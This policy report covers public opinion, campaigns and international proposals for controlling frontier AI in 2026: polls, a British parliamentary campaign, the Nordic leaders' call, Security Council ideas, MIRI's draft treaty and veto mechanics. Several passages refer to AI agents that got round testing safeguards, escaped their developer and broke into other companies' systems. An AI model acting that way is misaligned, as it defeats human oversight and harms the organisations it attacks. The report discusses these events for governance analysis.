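When a poll offers only two answers, people who want AI development to slow down but not stop have to choose one that doesn't match their view. Quinnipiac offered a slower pace as a separate answer, and only 30% chose a pause, although 77% wanted one or the other. Data for Progress also combined a temporary pause and a permanent ban in one question, so its result doesn't show which of them people supported. Campaigners can therefore accurately cite two thirds of American voters as backing a pause, while their opponents can cite fewer than a third.

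Competition with China also makes public opinion harder to interpret. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers. An agreement that slowed both countries would satisfy them, but if China refused, they would have to choose between safety and competition. When Public First asked a similar question, nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

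Sponsors can also influence results through the questions they choose. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, had YouGov ask 1,118 Americans about the "better us than China" argument in five different ways. Most rejected it every time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Figures on support for a treaty are particularly shaky. Guerreschi, who runs a small campaign for a treaty led by the United States and China, writes that 77% of American voters support a strong international treaty, but he gives no source.

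There is little sign that the open letters created this caution. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 63% already wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, before the break-ins and most of the letters. The 68% support for the pause and ban in 2026 came from a different question, so the two figures do not show a rise. Opinion about jobs has clearly changed, but most of the letters barely discuss jobs. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 73% of American adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

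In November 2026, American voters considered about 45 local measures on data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. These votes give politicians a reason to regulate data centres, but they are weak evidence of whether voters would support a treaty on frontier models.

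### Experiments on messages

Experiments that give different messages to randomly chosen groups can show what caused an opinion, which polls cannot. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted online. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. All then rated how much various risks worried them. Emma Hoes, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, gives the total sample as 10,800 and says that people consistently put current threats first.

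The headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. That is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry. But the participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the result does not show that their concern lasted or that they would have written to a politician.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners who tested messages themselves, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and do not see how the warnings relate to their own lives. In their tests, messages about work, relationships and mental health raised more concern. The team works for advocacy groups and a communications agency, which have an interest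 in showing that better messages work, but its explanation fits the data-centre votes.

### One campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI has tracked its success with politicians, a much smaller audience than the public. By 5 May 2026 it had persuaded 125 British legislators to sign a statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories mention the risk of extinction, say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to introduce the binding regulation it had promised.

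lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, reports that about three staff did this work and held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The post's two authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline. Even so, a signature from someone who had not previously supported the campaign is fairly direct evidence that a briefing changed what that person would say in public.

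The campaign's own history suggests that politicians also copy each other. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) recalls that MPs and their staff told her nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and the campaign grew faster. She also credits events outside the campaign, including deepfakes and the speed of AI development, which makes the effect of the briefings harder to isolate.

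lgonza's post calls the campaign among the fastest in recent British history. It counts 16 months from December 2024, which gives about eight signatures a month, though García Martínez dates the first briefings to that September. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature law, gained fewer than four a month over five and a half years. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask", with a far larger staff, gained almost ten a month from 2005. Its supporters only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, a smaller commitment than ControlAI asks for, but the campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

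ControlAI's campaign has not yet led to a law. The group drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills introduced by individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

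Some supporters also have goals that are hard to reconcile with a ban. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Kamal Ahmed in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities.

The campaign mostly reached backbenchers, while the companies talked to ministers. lgonza's post counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers routinely meet companies, and the figures do not show what anyone said. But they help explain how the campaign won over so many legislators without changing the government's position.

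### From an essay to a leaders' statement

The events of September 2026 came so close together that they look like cause and effect. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became public at about the same time as Sobel's bill. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland released their call for control of frontier models, with 22 signatories.

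In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti wrote that Coxon's warning "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up". The warning cannot have caused the two bills he then mentions, because ControlAI had drafted Sobel's bill before the resignation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their American version the week before.

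There is better evidence that people in the AI industry influenced the Nordic call. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper VG he was responding to concerns voiced by representatives of AI companies. The call itself, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Leaders may give whichever reasons sound best, but Støre did not need to credit the companies.

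That does not show Amodei's essay was decisive. Nine days is a short time for 22 leaders to agree on a text, so drafting may have begun before he published it. The July break-ins could have prompted both the essay and the leaders' call. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays a Politico interview, says the organisers cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for urgent action. It adds that the call does not ask anyone to slow down, which was the essay's main demand.

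Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, was asked on the radio what an international appeal for oversight of frontier AI models would change. He acknowledged the doubt, but said governments had little choice other than to use every diplomatic tool they had (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026). The appeal is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its listed backers at launch.

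The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were unreceptive. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Amodei and Sam Altman briefed the Security Council the next day. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as quoted in Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026).

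The British government went further in November, when Burnham announced that controlling AI would be his main goal for the G20 and that he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. The MPs and peers had asked him to use the G20 presidency this way, and Støre had publicly hoped he would. The campaign may have made the announcement easier, but in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham relied on the view of his government's own AI Security Institute that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

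### When governments listen to experts

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share basic values, an account of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to see. Scientists in the same field who disagree about the cause do not qualify, nor does a campaign whose supporters share a goal but have no common way of testing claims.

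Haas thought such experts matter most when officials are unsure what their country's interests are, often after a crisis. The experts also have to agree with each other and have access to power, preferably through government jobs. In his study of efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, governments that had given marine scientists and ecologists official positions adopted stronger pollution controls than governments that had not.

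Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s American strategists at the RAND Corporation and at universities near Boston argued that two enemies could both gain from limits that made a surprise attack less tempting. Several of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration. Soviet scientists heard the same ideas at the Pugwash conferences, private East–West meetings that began in 1957. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. The strategists could not test their theory, because nobody had fought a nuclear war with such arsenals. Adler argued that it prevailed both because experts found it convincing and because politicians found it useful.

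On AI, Britain meets two of Haas's conditions, since ministers are uncertain and have a respected institute to consult. Agreement among experts is weaker. Many accept that AI could escape human control, but Yann LeCun does not consider the break-ins evidence of that, and the company staff who signed the statement disagreed about whether to slow down. Experts have poor access in Washington because the government's testing centre is weak. The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash and might prepare Chinese and American officials to negotiate. But the strategists Adler described succeeded after a president listened to them, and Trump has shown no interest in limits.

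### Bans that the main possessors did not join

Campaigns have won binding treaties without the support of the most powerful states. In 1992 six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Mines kill civilians for decades after a war, and doctors and aid workers could show the injuries. Weapons talks in Geneva, which required consensus, produced only new restrictions on mines in 1996. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited any government that wanted a full ban to sign one in Ottawa by the end of 1997.

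The Ottawa process avoided the consensus rule by letting a two-thirds vote settle disputed points at the final negotiations in Oslo. In December 1997, 122 states signed the mine ban treaty. The United States stayed out after the others refused its request for an exception for mines in Korea. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also never joined.

Members of the landmine ban have nonetheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost ended, even among many countries outside the treaty. The treaty has no permanent inspectors. States report on their own stocks, and campaigners compare these reports with evidence from the field in a yearly publication, *Landmine Monitor*.

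Russia, a major possessor of landmines, never joined the treaty banning them, and its absence eventually weakened the treaty. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the Russian threat. Finland had recently withdrawn when it helped write the call for control of AI.

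The campaign to ban nuclear weapons followed a similar path but had less effect. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, founded in 2007, also stressed what the weapons do to people. In July 2017 states at a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, and it took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the conference, and none has given up a weapon because of the treaty. Supporters say the treaty makes nuclear weapons less respectable, and point to banks and pension funds that have stopped investing in the companies that make them.

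Many of the states that banned landmines had them, so the treaty removed weapons even without the great powers. The members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons had none to destroy. An AI treaty without the United States and China would look more like the nuclear ban, because its members make few of the models they would be giving up. They could still refuse to buy from companies that broke the rules, which would affect an AI company much more than a nuclear arsenal.

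### Whose interests the pressure serves

Since 2023, the open letters have drawn suspicion that AI companies gain from warning about their own products. An article in The Wire Science asks why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that warning of a hypothetical danger costs companies less than dealing with the harm they do now.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The claim requires that such talk increases hype and investment, and that the hype draws attention away from those harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which in turn caused more people to worry about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support the view that talk of extinction does not distract individuals. It may still distract ministries and research funders,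 whose time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effect on their agendas and funding as an open question.

The industry's political spending also fits poorly with the charge that big companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 American elections opposing politicians they consider insufficiently supportive of AI. A high compute threshold can also spare smaller firms. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause only systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes, and very few companies can pay for a training run that large.

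The outcome in Washington gives the critics a stronger argument. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards. Shortly before the poll, Trump and about twenty technology executives had agreed on voluntary measures that the companies were free to abandon, with no new binding federal rules. Both American bills to ban superintelligence were still in committee after the November elections.

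Another complaint is that the people with the most to lose from badly designed rules have little say in them. A former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, writes in IPS Journal that the outside speakers at the Security Council's September meeting were technology executives and one scientist, Yoshua Bengio. Apart from member states' representatives, the Council heard no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society. It also did not discuss jobs or inequality, which may matter more to a country with no frontier AI company than losing control of one.

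Some governments in the Global South spoke for themselves. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic call, which asks that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations. But of the 20 states whose leaders signed it at launch, 11 were European and none was in Latin America or South Asia.

Public opinion in those regions may differ too. Public First polled six rich Western countries. In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of Chinese and 80% of Indonesian respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and in poorer countries internet users tend to be richer and more urban than average. The poll also predates the break-ins. A government whose voters see AI mainly as an opportunity will probably care more about getting access to it than about slowing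 it down.

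## The main proposals and how a single state can block them

The governments that responded to public alarm in September 2026 asked for less than most campaigners did. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. The text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, fits on one page. The signatories write that AI could improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies, but that frontier models pose serious risks if people manage them badly. They mention AI systems that recently got round testing safeguards and broke into real computers. AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", they write, and stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to its benefits. They then make three requests:

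1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

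The first request is odd because companies can test their own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory. The institution in the third request would convene states when a model reached a threshold, but nothing in the appeal would oblige anyone to stop. The appeal contains no deadline or number, so a government could sign it without changing any law.

The Finnish page lists 22 names, representing the European Commission and 20 states: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts differ, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. She also notes that Japan and India had not signed.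 Other leaders could still sign, and 12 more states had done so by late November.

### Ideas put to the Security Council

On 23 September, France, which held the UN Security Council presidency that month, convened a meeting on AI and international security. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue. Delangue heads Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

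Their requests were more specific than the Nordic call. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for common ways to measure what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to evaluate frontier models and verify agreements about them.

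Amodei's proposed ban would be easy to accept because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids making biological weapons by any means. But the convention has no inspectors, and a new clause about AI would not provide any.

The main proposals differ in what they would limit and in whose consent they need.

| Proposal | What it limits | What someone would have to observe | Who must consent | Position in early December 2026 |
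|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident registry | Nothing directly; companies must report failures | Break-ins and escapes, including any that companies leave out | Governments of the countries where companies build and test models | Scientists, company heads and the Nordic signatories want one; no global registry exists |
| Agreed red lines | Particular uses and behaviours | Models' behaviour in tests, and what users do with them | Every state whose conduct a red line would cover | No agreed list |
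| IAEA-like agency | Whatever its treaty specifies, such as training compute or capability | Chips, data centres, training runs, test results | Above all the United States and China | The Nordic signatories want states to explore it |
| Joint research laboratory | Nothing, unless states also ban frontier work elsewhere | Under such a ban, secret training elsewhere | The states that pay; for a ban, the United States and China too | Proposals only |
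| MIRI's draft agreement | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Where AI chips are, what they do, and what researchers work on | The United States and China, then nearly everyone else | Published draft without political backing |
| US–China incident channel | Nothing | Nothing; each side chooses what to tell the other | Both governments | Agreed in September 2026 without a start date |

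The joint laboratory is the hardest of these to classify. CERN, the usual model, lets European countries share the cost of particle accelerators but does not stop anyone else from building one. An AI laboratory on the same terms could do valuable safety research, but it might also add another competitor to the race. A 2023 proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues would avoid this by making the shared laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Inspectors would then have to look for secret training everywhere else, so this version would need the same checks as a ban. The member states would also have to agree on who may hold the weights.

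The agency might be easier to achieve as part of a larger scheme. In The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an adviser on defence and technology policy suggests several layers: binding national laws in the countries that host the laboratories, agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing before release, compulsory incident reporting across borders, and a scientific panel. Only the most capable systems would face inspections like the IAEA's, based on monitoring compute. States could start with the other layers while they still disagreed about inspections.

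### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, has gone further than most by drafting a full treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades.

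The draft would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored, while smaller runs would remain unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, even those trained with more compute than the new limit. The limit is strict even by the standards of 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is also a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

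The lower threshold would affect quite small projects. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave at most eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. A server with that many would pass 10²² operations in about five weeks, so a university department that trained a model on one over the summer would need international permission.

Scher and colleagues chose low compute thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and guessing too high could be disastrous. Algorithms keep improving, so a model trained just under a fixed threshold in 2028 may be far more capable than one trained there in 2025. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as training. The research restrictions are its weakest point, because coalition officials would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to learn what researchers were doing. A better training method can be a few lines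 of code, which is much harder to detect than the thousands of expensive, specialised chips a frontier model needs.

An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could admit others later. The coalition would use sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips against countries that refused to join, and would "disrupt" their work on superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues say the coalition has to be global because partial agreements would gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.

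They say that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. They also concede that it would give up useful AI, cost the industry and its investors money, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and surrender the American lead. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting even if the chance of human extinction is only 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller could reasonably reject the treaty, so agreement about the risk would have to come first.

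### What Washington and Beijing have said

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, spoke for the United States at the September Council meeting. He said rapid progress in AI was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He accepted international dialogue but said it must not "drift towards global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he pointed to domestic measures such as working with AI companies on tests and setting up clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities. He told the other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people, as American legislators would for Americans.

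The break-ins of 2026 do not seem to have changed this position. Kratsios had said "We totally reject global governance of AI" at a summit in New Delhi in February, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that he made the same argument to the Security Council in September 2025. But the administration left room for limited cooperation. In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

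Trump has taken the same position himself. Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, and added, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly". He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)).

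Trump's stated reason is that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). This is a good argument against rules that China could ignore, but a weaker one against rules that bind both countries and that each can check. Even so, an equal limit would affect them unequally, because the country in the lead gives up more when both stop, and Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". A leading country might still accept that loss if it thought the race itself was dangerous, but Trump has dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

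Trump's alternative is self-regulation. Days after the Council meeting, he announced a voluntary accord with technology chiefs at the White House. According to the Indian Express, they pledged to monitor models internally, have a team verify that monitoring, bring in outside auditors and set up independent oversight at board level. Trump called the pledges "morally binding". Like the first request in the Nordic call, they involve outsiders checking a company's work, but none of them gives another government the right to see what the auditors find.

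Chinese officials have not rejected a slowdown as bluntly as Trump has, but they responded to Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering". At the Security Council the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for development and security to be given equal weight. He also called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He spent much of his speech on American conduct, accusing "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. A government that sees American chip controls as an attempt at monopoly may well suspect that a slowdown would keep it behind the United States.

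In November 2025 Xi promoted China's own proposal for an institution, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Chinese officials wanted to base it in Shanghai. At home, China requires companies to register algorithms and label AI-generated content. These two requirements show that Beijing is comfortable with regulating AI, but they would not limit how capable a Chinese model may become.

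### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. The White House statement gave no start date for the channel, and InfoCom noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

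The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, describes how the channel might help. If AI agents from an American company got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might think it was a deliberate attack, and Washington currently has no clear way to assure it that it wasn't. With a channel, an official could explain the incident before anyone retaliated.

However, that official would first have to know about an incident. OpenAI took several days to notice that its agents had escaped in July, so during those days an American official could have honestly denied an escape and been wrong. The channel would work much better if both countries made their companies report incidents quickly to their own governments.

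War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016 President Obama used the same system to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the military information called for by the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

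Neither government promised in September to limit anything, so there is nothing for inspectors to verify. If a country doesn't use the channel, that could mean it had no incidents, failed to notice one or chose to hide it. War on the Rocks gives several reasons why the two governments would go no further. Cheating on AI limits is hard to detect, neither wants to disclose what its systems can do, and neither knows how large the military advantages of AI will be. There is also little interest in arms control in general, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

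A hotline can still come before a more ambitious agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months after the hotline agreement. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for five years, and the public was worried about fallout, so the hotline contributed little to the treaty.

According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A small drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Compliance with either would be very hard to check from outside, because a satellite can detect a missile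 launch but not whether a person approved it.

Bessent had also said before the trip that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful even without a treaty, because countries that test models in similar ways can understand each other's results. The Straits Times also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

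### Four kinds of veto

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can pass a substantive resolution only if nine of its 15 members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so they cannot use the veto to block discussion. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, under President Biden, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Council returned to the subject several times, most recently before the September meeting in an informal session on 2 September, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026).

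The Council can make binding rules when its permanent members want to restrain others. In 2004 it voted unanimously for Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to stop terrorists and other private groups from getting weapons of mass destruction. A ban on helping such groups use AI to make biological weapons might pass in the same way. A limit on training frontier models would restrain companies in the United States and China, and either government could veto it. The veto cannot stop other states from negotiating a treaty outside the Council, so it would matter mainly if they later asked the Council to punish a violation.

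A consensus rule does more damage at the drafting stage, because it lets any participant block the text itself. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. Talks on cyberattacks went somewhat better. According to the Indian Express article, a UN expert group first met in 2004 and by 2015 had produced 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's emergency response teams. But in 2017 the next group deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war.

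Consensus has an advantage, since the United States, Russia and China all accepted the 11 norms. But talks move only as fast as the slowest participant, and AI companies release new models every few months. Russia's deputy UN ambassador told the Security Council that each state should set its own controls on AI and that any dialogue should be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

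The G20 group of large economies, which Britain has made the centre of its plans, also decides by consensus. The United States hosts the 2026 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Patrick (2026), citing his sources, reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). Trump says Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)), but tariff cuts and a trade truce are among the issues they have yet to settle, so AI may get little time.

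Britain takes over the presidency for 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because Trump will still be in office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's planned Manchester compact can contain only what Trump accepts, unless Britain invites willing states to sign without the others. The November 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg is a rough precedent, since the United States boycotted it and the leaders who attended adopted a declaration anyway.

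Negotiators can also create a veto by accident when they write the conditions for a treaty to take effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban required ratification by each of 44 named states. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change instead required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and refused to ratify. Russia had produced 17%, so the others could not reach 55% without it. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after it had obtained European support for joining the World Trade Organization.

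A similar formula for AI might use each country's share of computing power in the largest known clusters, which is about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. If the treaty required countries with more than 85% of that compute to join before it took effect, either the United States or China could block it. With a threshold between 25% and 85%, only the United States could. Between 10% and 25%, the treaty would need one of the two but not both. At 10% or less, the other countries could bring it into force by themselves, but it would then cover only a tenth of the compute.

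The last kind of veto is a refusal to join, which needs no voting rule. The MIRI estimates suggest that a refusal by either the United States or China would undermine a limit on training, though how long this remains true depends on how quickly others catch up. Smaller countries could eventually do the same. If a strict treaty covered the United States and China, a third government might profit by offering their companies land, electricity and freedom from inspection. That is why Scher and colleagues want to find existing chips and track new ones before they can be moved.

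### Ways round a veto

The simplest way around a consensus rule is to vote in the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote and nobody has a veto. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members this way in February 2026, over American opposition. After the expert group on cyber norms failed, the Assembly set up two processes in 2018, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States, and both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. A majority can therefore create institutions, fund research and agree on definitions, but it can't make a treaty binding on states that haven't ratified it.

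The aviation agency ICAO uses a stronger form of majority voting, in which two thirds of its council can adopt a standard. If AI had a similar system, the United States could not block a testing standard, but it could give notice that it would not comply, as countries can in aviation. Other governments could then decide whether to allow American companies' models into their markets. But the United States would first have to join the agency that set the standard.

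Another option is a club whose members get benefits that outsiders do not. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, banned its members from trading those chemicals with countries outside it. A country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers, and eventually every UN member joined.

An AI club could restrict access to its markets or to chips. The signatories of the Nordic call have some leverage of both kinds, because they include Germany and several other rich markets, as well as the Netherlands, where ASML is based. But ASML's lithography machines contain American parts, including the light source, and American companies design most of the chips, so the US government can obstruct a club that tries to use the supply chain against the United States.

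The United States is already building a coalition on chips for another purpose. On 15 November it and nine partners in its Pax Silica initiative signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had also signed the Nordic call. These countries may find it awkward to punish American AI companies while relying on American chips.

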